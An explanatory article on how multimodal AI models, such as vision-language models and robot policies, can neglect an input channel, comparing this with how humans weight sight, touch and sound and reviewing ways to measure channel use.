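# When multimodal models neglect an input channel and why it matters for safety

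## What it means for a model to neglect an input channel

A multimodal model is a neural network that computes one output from more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text or video and sound. Such a model neglects an input channel when its output stays almost the same whatever that channel contains, even though the channel carries information that the task needs and the model could use. Researchers have found channel neglect in systems that answer questions about photographs, systems that classify video clips by picture and sound, and robots that take written instructions.

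The plainest example comes from robotics. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which many robotics groups test their systems, a robot arm faces several objects and a one-line instruction tells it what to do with them. In much of the training data, each arrangement of objects goes with a single task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the arrangements but changed the instruction to ask for a different object in the same scene. Over ten tasks of this kind, the policy OpenVLA-OFT (the program that chooses the robot's movements) touched the newly named object in 2.0% of trials and the object it had always picked up in that scene in 99.6%. The arm went on to complete the old task, which nobody had requested, in 97.6% of trials, so clumsiness does not explain the result.

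### Channels, encoders and fusion

A channel is one stream of input. It may be a modality, which is a kind of signal such as image, sound, text or depth, or one view within a modality. A robot with a camera over the table, another on its wrist and a written instruction has three channels. An encoder is the part of the network that turns one channel's raw data into a list of numbers, called features, for later layers to use. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual classifier, in which every channel has its own encoder and a prediction head uses all the features to assign a probability to each possible label.

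Fusion is the point at which information from different channels joins. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) classify fusion by depth, using a network of L layers whose channels meet at layer F. Fusion is early if F = 1, because the first layer already mixes the inputs. It is late if F = L, in which case each channel runs through its own stack of layers and the network combines only the results. Anything in between is intermediate fusion.

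A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a long list of numbers. A vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, and a connector converts these lists to the format of word tokens. The language model then receives the image and text tokens as one sequence. In every layer, an operation called attention lets tokens draw information from other tokens, using weights that the network computes for each input. At the last position, the model produces a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score normally comes next in the answer.

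A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers build most VLAs by further training a vision-language model (VLM) on demonstrations. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, π0.5, which uses image tokens from two cameras, instruction tokens, and action tokens. The action tokens begin as random noise, and the network turns them into a short sequence of arm movements in a few steps. The instruction can influence those movements in two ways. Action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or image tokens can take in an object's name from the instruction and pass the object's location to the action tokens.

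A typical instruction is dozens of tokens long, while the images take up hundreds or thousands, according to Fang and colleagues. This difference alone doesn't determine whether a model neglects the instruction, because attention can give one word more weight than a thousand image patches, though nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

### Three conditions

A model neglects a channel when the following hold together:

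- **Need.** The channel carries information about the correct output that the other channels do not supply.
- **Readability.** The model can extract that information.
- **Lack of influence.** If someone replaces the content of the channel and leaves the other channels alone, the output barely changes.

Readability has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, the finished network holds the information in its internal states, so a probe, a simple classifier that takes those states as input, can recover it. In the loose sense, the same encoder would have learned to extract the information if it had trained on that channel alone. The gap between the two can be large. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, trained image and sound encoders on VGG-Sound, a set of video clips labeled by what can be heard in them, then froze each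 encoder and fitted a simple classifier on top. The image encoder trained alone reached 23.2% accuracy, while those trained together with sound reached between 13.3% and 17.7%, depending on the training method. The architecture could therefore extract more usable information from the images than it learned to extract in joint training. Neglect seems a fair word for failing to use a channel that is readable in either sense, though the fix differs. An encoder that never learned its channel needs more training, whereas a network that has the information but doesn't act on it needs a change further downstream.

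Four other situations look like neglect because the output does not follow one of the inputs. The simplest is poor perception, where the encoder cannot resolve the small print on a scanned page however it is trained, so the print is not readable even in the loose sense.

Justified down-weighting can also be mistaken for neglect. The reliability of a cue is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose two thermometers make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The best estimate of the temperature weights each reading in proportion to its reliability, giving 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, so the second thermometer should have little effect on the estimate.

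A channel is redundant if, in the training data, it adds no information to the other channels. A subtitle track that repeats the speech word for word is redundant for anyone who can hear. Zhang, Latham and Saxe show that when two inputs to a simplified late-fusion network are perfectly correlated, the network fits the output with one and never learns to use the other, which doesn't hurt its performance on such data.

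Lastly, dominance concerns only cases where the channels disagree and one of them decides the output. The other channel may still affect the output when the two agree or when the dominant one provides little evidence. The model may also be right to follow the dominant channel. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave VLMs a picture and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a text about a grey one. They estimated how strongly each source supported its answer on its own, and separately how much weight the model gave to each kind of evidence. They found that a model can follow the text even while it weights visual evidence more heavily, because the passage is the stronger evidence. Counting how often the model follows the text would not reveal this.

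### How much a channel adds

Information theory puts a number on need. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Let Y be the correct output and X1 and X2 two channels. The quantity that matters for X2 is I(Y; X2 | X1), the information that X2 adds about Y for someone who already knows X1. It comes from a chain rule that Yu and colleagues use in their analysis:

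I(Y; X1, X2) = I(Y; X1) + I(Y; X2 | X1)

The left side cannot exceed the entropy H(Y), the total uncertainty about the correct output Y. So the more information X1 provides about Y, the less X2 can add.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) splits the total further. Redundant information is what either channel could supply by itself, unique information is present in only one channel, and synergistic information appears only when both channels are present. The information in X1 by itself is its redundant part plus its unique part, and I(Y; X2 | X1) is the unique part of X2 plus the synergy. The conditional measure is the right one here because it leaves out redundant information and counts only what would be lost if X2 disappeared.

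Synergy is the least intuitive of these, and exclusive-or is the standard example. If two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, either coin alone gives no information about Y. Together they determine it, so the synergy is one bit and the other components are zero. An engineer who tested each coin separately would conclude that neither channel mattered, yet a model that neglected either one could only guess. With a logical "and", where Y is 1 only if both coins show heads, about 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 bits are synergistic. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives sarcasm as a natural task in which facial expression and tone of voice need to be interpreted together.

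Researchers still disagree on how to make this split for three or more variables. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) describes it as an open challenge, and Liang and colleagues adopt one of several definitions. The sum of unique and synergistic information does not depend on the definition chosen, because it is the conditional mutual information.

### A layout that gives the task away

A hypothetical example shows how a model can neglect a channel and still look nearly perfect. A robot knows ten equally common tasks and works with ten table layouts, each with its usual task. The instruction asks for the layout's usual task in 98% of episodes and for one of the other nine, picked at random, in the remaining 2%. The robot always completes the task it attempts.

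A policy that reads the instruction succeeds in every episode, while a policy that looks only at the layout and does the usual task succeeds in 98% of them. Ignoring the instruction therefore lowers the success rate on an ordinary test by two percentage points. If the instruction in every episode is changed to name an unusual task for that layout, the policy that ignores it always fails, while the other still succeeds every time.

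The uncertainty about the task is log2(10), or 3.32 bits. The layout removes 3.12 bits and leaves 0.20 for the instruction to add. Because the instruction alone determines the task, the layout has no unique or synergistic information about it, so 3.12 bits are redundant and 0.20 are unique to the instruction. About 6% of the information therefore distinguishes a policy that uses the instruction from one that ignores it.

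A drop of two percentage points in the success rate is easy to overlook in practice. Fang and colleagues report average success rates of 97.1%, 94.2% and 96.9% for three well-known policies on the standard LIBERO tests, so even in simulation with the usual instructions, robot arms fail in 2.9% to 5.8% of trials for one reason or another. In 500 ordinary episodes, the deaf policy would fail ten more times, and an engineer could easily attribute those failures to bad grasps.

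The example also shows that how much a model needs a channel depends on the set of situations it faces. Although the wiring and the wording of the instructions are unchanged in the swapped test, each of the nine other tasks is now equally likely, so the instruction adds log2(9), or 3.17 bits. That is about fifteen times as much as before.

Influence raises a related difficulty. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, write the dependence between instruction and action, given what the camera sees, as

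I(instruction; action | vision) = H(instruction | vision) − H(instruction | action, vision) ≤ H(instruction | vision)

If the scene nearly determines the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the dependence is too, whatever the policy. In the toy example, the dependence cannot exceed 0.20 bits even for the policy that obeys perfectly. Watching ordinary episodes therefore distinguishes the two policies only in the rare episode where the instruction isn't the one the scene predicts. This is why the third condition involves intervening to replace the channel's content.

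### An image too blurred to trust

When a photograph is heavily blurred, a VLM may begin to answer from the accompanying text. Whether this is neglect depends on what the blur removed. If the answer is no longer in the picture, the model doesn't need the image, so ignoring it isn't neglect. If traces of the answer remain, the image is a less reliable cue and should carry less weight. Barua and colleagues blurred images and replaced words in texts to varying degrees, and the models' preferences shifted smoothly towards whichever source was left intact. On scanned documents, even a mild blur moved one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, from the image's answer to the text's. This is probably sensible, since mild blur is enough to wipe out small print. It would be suspicious if a model relied on the text to the same degree whether the image was sharp or ruined.

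### An instruction that never mattered

If the 98% in the toy example were 100%, the instruction would be fully redundant in training, and no ordinary test could reveal whether the policy reads it. Real data come close to this. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO without ever showing it the instruction. On the subset in which the scenes differ by object, it succeeded in 99.6% of trials, compared with 98.8% for a policy that had the instruction. On the subset in which one scene serves several tasks, it succeeded in only 9.8%, compared with 97.4%. These figures describe the data more than any model, because they show how much of each subset can be solved from vision alone.

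Whether a policy neglects its instructions depends on the situations in which it is evaluated. A policy that learned from the first kind of data and later ignores a new instruction does not meet the definition on the training distribution, where it didn't need the instruction, but it does in a kitchen where people ask for different things. For a robot, the evaluation should cover the situations in which people will use it. The designers of a policy that takes instructions presumably meant the instructions to affect its behavior. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the term "visual shortcut" for visual features that are associated with a task and that the policy uses in place of the instruction.

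Lian and colleagues take their inequality to mean that such data prevent a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. That seems too strong a claim about the finished model. The inequality limits what the data can reward, but it doesn't determine how the model will respond to an unfamiliar instruction, and a policy that began as a VLM retains some of the VLM's ways of processing text. When Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from policies trained on LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT kept an average success rate of 69.1%, while π0 dropped to 18.5%. Part of the drop may have occurred because a missing instruction is itself an unfamiliar input. Still, similar data evidently left the two models depending on language to very different degrees.

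### An image encoded correctly and then overruled

A VLM shown a blue banana and asked for its colour may answer "yellow". One explanation is that the vision encoder never registered the blue. The other is that the network registered it, but the language prior, meaning the answer that the words alone make most likely, overrode it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations in ten VLMs, using 493 pictures of objects in altered colours and 727 in which the usual sizes were reversed.

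They first compared the network's internal states for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. The distance between the two indicates how strongly the network registers the difference. If blindness caused the wrong answers, this distance should be smaller when the model answers wrongly. It mostly was not. The average distance in successes divided by the average distance in failures ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. The smaller version of LLaVA-v1.5 did show the pattern that blindness predicts, but three other models showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Probe results also counted against blindness. A tenth of the way into the network, probes could already identify the colour about equally well whether the model went on to answer correctly or not, scoring above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the distance between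 internal states predicted success on individual pictures at 0.528, barely above chance.

Across the seven smaller models, the gap between the final-layer scores for "blue" and "yellow" was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.847. This is not very surprising, because the study counts an answer as correct when "blue" has the higher score in that layer, so the gap is close to a measure of correctness itself.

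In the causal experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the internal states partway through a run on the blue banana with those from a run on the yellow one. When they replaced the states at every token position, 60% to 84% of the answers flipped to the usual colour. One would expect this, because later layers compute only from those states, so replacing all of them amounts to showing the ordinary picture from that layer on. The partial replacements are more informative. Replacing only the image tokens' states kept between 70% and practically all of the effect, while replacing only the text tokens' states flipped at most 2% of answers. At that depth, then, the image tokens still carried the colour, and the answer depended on it.

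The study makes a good case against blindness, at least for bright colours on digitally altered pictures. The evidence from the size questions is weaker, because answers changed a good deal when the question asked for the smaller object instead of the larger. All three conditions for channel neglect hold for a picture where the model answers "yellow" to both bananas, with readability in the strict sense. They do not hold for the models overall, since the models gave the image's answer on 58% to 96% of the colour pictures. Neglect comes in degrees, and a model may attend to a channel in general while neglecting it where expectation is strongest.

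Robots show a closely related problem. Zhang and colleagues moved objects away from their training positions and found that attention in π0.5 followed the named object to its new position, while the arm usually went to the old one. When they blocked the direct route from instruction to action, the arm reached the moved object in 64 of 200 episodes instead of 29. When they blocked the route through the image tokens, it never did. The model was therefore using the camera image, but the instruction had more influence and directed the arm towards the object's position in training. "Neglect" is a slightly awkward word for this, and "unjustified dominance" fits better.

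### Other names for the problem

Several research groups have described this family of failures under different names, which don't mean quite the same thing. "Unimodal bias" is the oldest name in common use. *RUBi* (2019), a paper on answering questions about images, uses it for the regularities a model picks up from the question alone, which emphasizes the channel the model relies on. Zhang, Latham and Saxe use the same term for a network learning from its channels at different times during training.

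The term "greedy learning" emphasises speed. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to rely on whichever channel it can learn from fastest and then stops learning to use the rest. Their measure, which is close to influence, is how much accuracy each channel's branch of the network loses when it is cut off from the other channel. In a model that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost 1%. A training method that balanced the two channels gave better results on new data, which suggests that the colour images added useful information.

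The term "modality competition" comes from *Modality Competition* by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022). They prove that in a simple late-fusion network, the encoders compete during training and the losing channels remain unexplored. Du and colleagues' term, "modality laziness", emphasizes the weak encoders that result from joint training.

The terms "competition" and "laziness" both describe encoders that never learned their channel properly. This is neglect only in the loose sense, which concerns whether the channel's information can be read from the network. Neither term covers the blue banana case, in which the network encodes the right colour but answers with the wrong one.

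## How people combine the senses, and when one sense wins

To judge whether a model gives a channel too little weight, we need some idea of how much weight it should get. Researchers who study human perception have long asked the same question about the senses. They have a formula for weighting each sense, and they have tested how closely people follow it.

### The reliability-weighted rule

Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it between finger and thumb. Vision gives one estimate of the block's height and touch gives another, each with some random error. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average:

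combined estimate = wV × (visual estimate) + wH × (touch estimate), with wV + wH = 1

The H stands for "haptic", the usual word in this field for information from active touch. If neither sense is biased and their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a variance of wV²σV² + wH²σH², where σV and σH are the standard deviations of the two errors. Calculus gives the weights that make this as small as possible:

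wV = (1/σV²) / (1/σV² + 1/σH²)

wH = (1/σH²) / (1/σV² + 1/σH²)

Each sense's weight is proportional to its reliability, as with the two thermometers in the previous section. With these weights the reliabilities add, so the combined variance σ² satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σV² + 1/σH² and is smaller than either sense's variance. If the errors also follow a bell curve and no height is more likely than another in advance, the weighted average is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the height that makes the two readings most probable.

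Suppose vision gives an estimate of 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 55 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 51 mm with a standard deviation of about 0.9 mm. If the person's vision is then blurred until its standard deviation is 4 mm, and both readings stay the same, the weights become 0.2 for vision and 0.8 for touch, and the combined estimate moves to 54 mm. The blurred view still helps a little, since the combined standard deviation is 1.8 mm, compared with 2 mm for touch alone.

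An equally weighted average of vision and touch has a variance of 1.25 before the blur, which is worse than vision alone, and 5 after it, which is worse than touch alone. So a system that weights all its channels equally can do worse than one that ignores a channel completely.

### How a small conflict reveals the weights

When the seen height and the felt height agree, every set of weights gives the same answer, and an experimenter learns nothing about them. The cue-conflict method makes the two disagree slightly. The experimenter then looks for the ordinary block, with no conflict, that seems exactly as tall as the conflicting one. Its height is the point of subjective equality, or PSE, and the visual weight follows from it:

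wV = (PSE − felt height) / (seen height − felt height)

In the example before the blur, this is (51 − 55) / (50 − 55), or 0.8.

This measures only what people do. To test whether they weight the senses correctly, the experimenter also needs to know how variable each sense is on its own, which takes separate trials with vision only and touch only. Those trials fix the predicted weights before the experimenter introduces a conflict between vision and touch, so the prediction can't be adjusted afterward to fit the results.

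An average answer between the two cues doesn't prove that the person combined them, either. Someone who followed vision on 80% of trials and touch on the other 20% would also average 51 mm in the example, but their answers would have a variance of 5.6, compared with 0.8 for true combination. So the better experiments check precision as well as the average.

### Seen and felt size, seen and heard position

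Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran the best-known test of the rule in 2002. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall, that they could see in a three-dimensional display and feel through two robotic devices, one pushing back on the index finger and one on the thumb. The display showed the bar as random dots, and the experimenters made vision less reliable by randomly shifting the dots in depth. On each trial, participants were presented with two bars for one second each and said which was taller. The seen and felt heights matched for one bar and differed by up to 6 mm for the other.

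With touch alone, people could reliably tell two bars apart when their heights differed by about 8.5%. With vision alone, they needed a difference of 4% for the clean display and 20% for the noisiest. The formula therefore predicts that the visual weight should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases. The measured weights fell in much the same way, and people using both senses were about as precise as the rule predicts. Nobody noticed the conflicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have reset the weights within the second that each bar was shown.

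Ernst and Banks suggested how the brain could get the same result without calculating variances. In their proposal, each neuron in a visual group responds most to one particular height, and a similar group responds to touch. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity among the visual neurons, while a noisy one produces a low, wide hump. If the brain multiplies the two groups' activity height by height, the product peaks closer to the sharper pattern, so the senses are weighted correctly even though no part of the system represents the weights.

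A second test came from ventriloquism, in which the voice seems to come from the puppet. The usual explanation was that vision "captures" sound. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) paired brief blobs of light with clicks. They asked people to imagine each pair as a ball hitting the screen, and to say which of two hits was further left. In one of the two, they moved the light up to 5° to one side and the click the same distance to the other. For one typical observer, the error in locating the click alone was about 6°. The error for the light alone ranged from about 1° for the smallest blob to about 20° for the largest, which was 64° wide.

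People placed the hit near the light when the blobs were small, near the click when they were largest, and about halfway between when they were medium-sized. One rule, with weights taken entirely from the single-sense trials, accounted for all three patterns. It also correctly predicted the gain in precision. When the two senses are equally reliable, combining them should reduce the error by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.414. Across six observers, the error with both senses was smaller than the average error with one by a factor of 1.425.

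The evidence for that agreement is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six observers did significantly better with both senses than with their better single sense, though the group average showed a clear improvement. The blur also had to be enormous for sound to dominate, because the clicks were unusually hard to locate. Listeners could place them only by the difference in arrival time between the ears. Alais and Burr estimate that about 10° of blur would be enough with natural hearing. That is still a lot of blur, which explains why people rarely notice sound capturing sight.

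People judge timing better by ear than by eye, so the rule predicts that sound should win. In *Auditory dominance over vision in the perception of interval duration*, Burr, Banks and Morrone (2009) found that sound tends to win when people judge how long an interval lasts.

### Visual capture, then and now

The older view was that vision dominates the other senses. The classic evidence is a 1964 experiment by Rock and Victor, described in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996). People held a 25 mm plastic square through a silk cloth and looked at it for five seconds through a lens that made it appear about 15.8 mm wide. They then felt other squares, without seeing them, and picked the one that matched. Their average choice was 16.2 mm, which gives vision a weight of about 0.96 by the formula above.

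Blurring what people see tests whether vision outranks touch or usually wins because it is more precise, since only in the second case should blurring greatly reduce its influence. Umemura (2014), in *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement*, describes an experiment by Heller in which people looked through stained glass, and vision's contribution dropped to about the level of touch. With the noisy dots of Ernst and Banks, people gave touch most of the weight. On this reading, visual capture is what the rule produces when vision's variance is much smaller than touch's.

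That can't fully explain Rock and Victor's result, though. Hershberger and Misceo repeated the lens experiment with 72 students, using squares that averaged 50 mm to the hand and 25 mm to the eye. Students who chose a matching square by touch picked one closer to the felt size, and those who chose by eye picked one closer to the seen size. In a second experiment, one group wasn't told which way to match until they had finished examining the square. Their matches averaged 43.2 mm by touch and 34.6 mm by eye. If the brain had merged the two sizes into one estimate and discarded the originals, both kinds of match should have given the same answer. It seems to have kept two estimates, each shifted partway towards the other.

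Hershberger and Misceo also offer another explanation of the 1964 result. Rock and Victor didn't tell participants to attend to size, so participants may have ignored what their fingers felt and later matched the square's look from memory. In the terms of the previous section, that would be neglect of touch rather than a combination of the senses. It probably isn't the full explanation either, since more than half of the people Rock and Victor later asked to open and close their eyes said the square felt larger with their eyes closed. Still, people with a working sense of touch may not have used it until someone gave them a reason to.

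### Do the two cues come from the same thing?

Averaging two cues makes sense only if they are about the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (2026) gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. Both cues help to locate the bird if it shook the branch, but if the wind did, the hunter should ignore the branch's movement. Judging whether two cues have a common cause is called causal inference in this field.

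In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Körding and colleagues included this judgement in an ideal observer model, which calculates the best possible answer from the given cues. The model estimates both where the cues come from and whether they share a source. It accurately predicted people's answers in two tasks of locating lights and sounds.

As an invented example of such a calculation, suppose that visual errors have a standard deviation of 3° and auditory errors have one of 4°. If a light and a sound share a source, the gap between the two readings comes only from these errors and has a standard deviation of 5°. Suppose also that shared and separate sources are equally common, and that any gap from −50° to 50° is equally likely when the sources are separate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a shared source from the size of the gap. The best estimate of the sound's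 position mixes the reliability-weighted average, in which vision has a weight of 0.64, with the auditory reading alone. The average's share of the mix equals the probability of a shared source.

| Gap between light and sound | Probability of a shared source | How far the light pulls the sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 83% | 2.7° |
| 10° | 52% | 3.3° |
| 15° | 8% | 0.8° |

With fixed weights, the pull would keep growing in proportion to the gap, reaching 9.6° at 15°. Here it grows, levels off and then almost disappears. People behave in roughly this way. A review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), describes how people gradually shift from combining sight and sound to separating them as the two move apart, with partial combination in between. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* (2009) recounts experiments in which people pointed to a sound and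 said whether it went with a light. When they thought it did, they pointed to about the weighted average of the two positions. When the light and sound were far apart, people reported separate events, and the light either had no effect or pushed their answer slightly away from it.

People also use evidence other than position to judge whether two signals share a source. In Umemura's experiments, a device pulled on people's hands while they watched a surface bulge or cave in, and the pull changed what they saw. The effect disappeared when the hand was touching a different object from the one they saw. What people believe also matters. *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration* (Chen and Spence, 2017) describes a study by Miller in which people saw one shape and felt another. Those told that the shapes were two halves of the same object mostly reported the shape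 they saw, while those given vaguer instructions correctly reported the shape they felt.

Tools such as pliers make both parts of the problem harder because they separate the hand from the object and change how far the hand opens for an object of a given size. Takahashi and Watt (2014), in *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, gave people virtual pliers with three different ratios of tip opening to hand opening. The ratio changed how precisely people could feel an object's size, and the weight they gave to touch changed with it, close to the prediction. The same group had earlier found that whether people combined sight and touch depended on the object's distance from the tips of the tool, not from the hand.

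The size of the conflict matters in any cue-conflict test. Ernst and Banks kept the conflict below 11%, while Rock and Victor's lens nearly halved the square. A person who drops one cue when the two differ wildly may be sensibly judging that they come from different sources. The same goes for a model given a photograph and an unrelated caption.

### Where people depart from the rule

People do not always follow the rule, even when the conflict is moderate. Alais and Burr discuss an experiment by Battaglia and colleagues on locating lights and sounds, in which vision had more influence than its reliability justified. The conflict in that experiment always went in the same direction, so Alais and Burr suggest that people may have learned to correct for it, though they can't be certain this was the reason.

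*Task-uninformative visual stimuli improve auditory spatial discrimination in humans* (2019) reports a different kind of departure from the ideal observer. Listeners judged whether a tone came from the left or the right while shapes appeared on a screen. The shapes held no information about the correct answer, and an ideal observer that allowed for causal inference did equally well wherever they appeared. People did better when the shapes' positions matched those of the sounds. So an input channel can help people even when an ideal observer would gain nothing from it.

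Children seem to develop the weighting only after the age of eight to ten, and before then one sense dominates, according to Gori, Ober and colleagues (2020) in *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli*. Their own experiment compared 32 children with dyslexia to 32 without. Each child saw three flashes, heard three beeps or received both, and said whether the middle one was closer in time to the first or the last. The children with dyslexia were less precise with either sense alone, but their precision with both was about what the rule predicts from their precision with each. Their difficulty therefore seems to lie in perceiving each signal, not in combining the two. Without the single-sense trials, the experiment could not have separated these two explanations.

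### Missing the sound altogether

People sometimes fail to report a sound at all when a light appears with it, which is known as the Colavita effect. In 1974, Francis Colavita asked people to press one key for a tone and another for a light, and occasionally presented both together. In the first experiment, people responded only to the light on 98% of the combined trials, according to *Stimulus Onset Modulates Auditory and Visual Dominance* (Ciraolo, O’Hanlon and colleagues, 2020). They had no trouble responding to the tone when it came alone.

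The 98% is probably a poor measure of how often people miss sounds. Colavita passed off the combined trials as accidents, so participants may have thought the tone didn't call for a response. In later experiments, researchers told participants to expect combined trials, and the effect still appeared but was much smaller. In *Neurophysiological Correlates of Visual Dominance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that people responded only to the light on 4% of combined trials and only to the tone on 1%.

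*Semantic congruence impacts audiovisual processing in the Colavita effect* (Dyck, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that a picture and a sound match in meaning. Students saw pictures of animals, heard animal noises or spoken names, or received a picture and a sound together, and pressed a key for "visual", "auditory" or "both". When the picture and sound belonged to the same animal, students answered "visual" on 13% of the combined trials and "auditory" on 5%. When the animals differed, the rates were 10% and 3%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that people more easily perceive a cat and its miaow as a single event, which makes the sound easier to overlook. If so, the misses are partly a side effect of the grouping that helps people combine cues.

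The difference is small, and an earlier study by Koppen and colleagues found no effect of meaning on the number of misses. Dyck and colleagues added musical instruments in a third experiment, expecting people to fuse a cat with a drum even less often than a cat with a bark. The gap between "visual" and "auditory" errors was again widest for matching pairs, at about three percentage points. But it was about two points for the cat with the drum and one for the cat with the bark, the opposite of the predicted order. Overall error rates were also less than half those in the second experiment, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the details of the task.

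Sound sometimes wins, depending on how people respond. In *Listen to Your Heart*, Robinson, Chadwick and colleagues (2020) showed people a repeating picture with a repeating sound and asked them to respond when either changed. When people used one button for every change, sound slowed their responses to a new picture more than pictures slowed their responses to a new sound. When they had separate buttons for pictures and sounds, vision dominated. Their heart rate reacted to a change earlier when picture and sound came together than when either came alone. This suggests that people had taken in both, and it is hard to explain if one sense had blocked the other at the start. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the senses may compete late, around the time people choose a response. The blue banana in the previous section is a similar case, since the model encoded the right colour but answered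 with the wrong one.

Which sense appears to dominate can depend on whether researchers measure reaction times or errors, even within the same set of trials. Ciraolo and colleagues used a similar task with three buttons and varied which signal came first. Whichever sense had a clear head start tended to dominate. When picture and sound began together, reaction times showed that sound interfered with vision more than the reverse, but when people made errors, they were more likely to report only the picture.

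None of these tasks resembles flying a plane or driving a car. The participants were mostly students who sat waiting for brief signals and had nothing else to do. A pilot or driver has a demanding visual task, rarely hears alarms and has a strong reason to act on them. Some of these differences should make misses more common and others less common, so we cannot assume that laboratory miss rates apply to pilots or drivers.

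### The standard for a model

People follow the weighting rule closely enough to show that a physical system can realistically meet it, and can do so without calculating any variances. The standard is demanding because the weights must adjust quickly. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, people shifted most of the weight from vision to touch and back from one trial to the next, as the display changed. A system with a fixed preference for one channel fails this standard even if that channel is better on average.

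The test requires three measurements of a person or model: performance with each channel alone, the answer when the channels conflict slightly, and how that answer changes as one channel gets worse. Without the first measurement, researchers cannot tell whether one channel dominates because of a bias or because relying on it more is good judgement.

In the recent experiments on the Colavita effect, people who knew that both signals might come missed the sound on 3% to 13% of trials. They were under time pressure and could hear the sound perfectly well. Anyone who cites the effect to show that people ignore sound too should say which rate they mean. A model that gives the same answer whatever the sound track contains does something healthy adults rarely do, so human lapses are a weaker excuse for it than they may seem.

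## How to measure whether a model uses a channel

To show that a model neglects a channel, a researcher has to establish that the task requires the channel, that the model can read it, and that its content does not influence the model's answer. No common test covers all three. Researchers remove the channel, replace its content, make it conflict with another channel, estimate how much each input contributed to an answer, or examine the network's internals. The most common error is to conclude that a model ignores pictures because it does well without them.

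### Removing a channel

Wu and colleagues work with networks that have two branches, one per channel, with fusion layers between them. Each branch makes its own prediction, and normally both predictions draw on both channels. To cut a branch off, they replace what it receives from the other channel with the average of those features over the training set. The conditional utilization rate of channel 1 given channel 0 is

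u(1 | 0) = (A0 − A0′) / A0

where A0 is the accuracy of channel 0's branch when it has both channels, and A0′ is its accuracy after the cut. If a colour branch scores 80% with help from depth and 30% without it, the rate for depth given colour is 50/80, or about 0.63. That matches their hand-gesture network, where the rate for colour given depth was only 0.01.

They conclude that the network ignored colour almost completely. But if the depth images already show the gesture, colour adds little, and an ideal network would also score close to zero. Their other results suggest that a second channel helped only slightly. The best single-channel network reached 77.6% accuracy, the ordinary two-channel network 79.8%, and the two-channel network with balanced training 80.2%. The 0.4-point gain from balanced training is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that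 the ordinary network had been missing useful information.

Most VLMs don't have separable branches, so researchers simply leave the image out of the prompt. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, define the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image × 100%

On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 (43.8%) correctly without the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 71% (43.8/61.5). Random guessing among five options would give 20% accuracy and a mirage score of 33%, so the score should be reported with its chance level.

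The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the images removed. On all three, it was less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the same question without mentioning the missing image. A developer who tells the model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

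A model may also use a channel even when removing that channel doesn't lower its accuracy. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to say whether a caption fits a picture. If the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, the correct answer is "no", and it is probably still "no" after the picture is deleted. A model that answers "no" both times shows no drop in accuracy, even if it carefully compared the picture with the caption. Accuracy also can't drop when a model uses the picture but misreads it and answers incorrectly, because the answer was already wrong before the picture was deleted.

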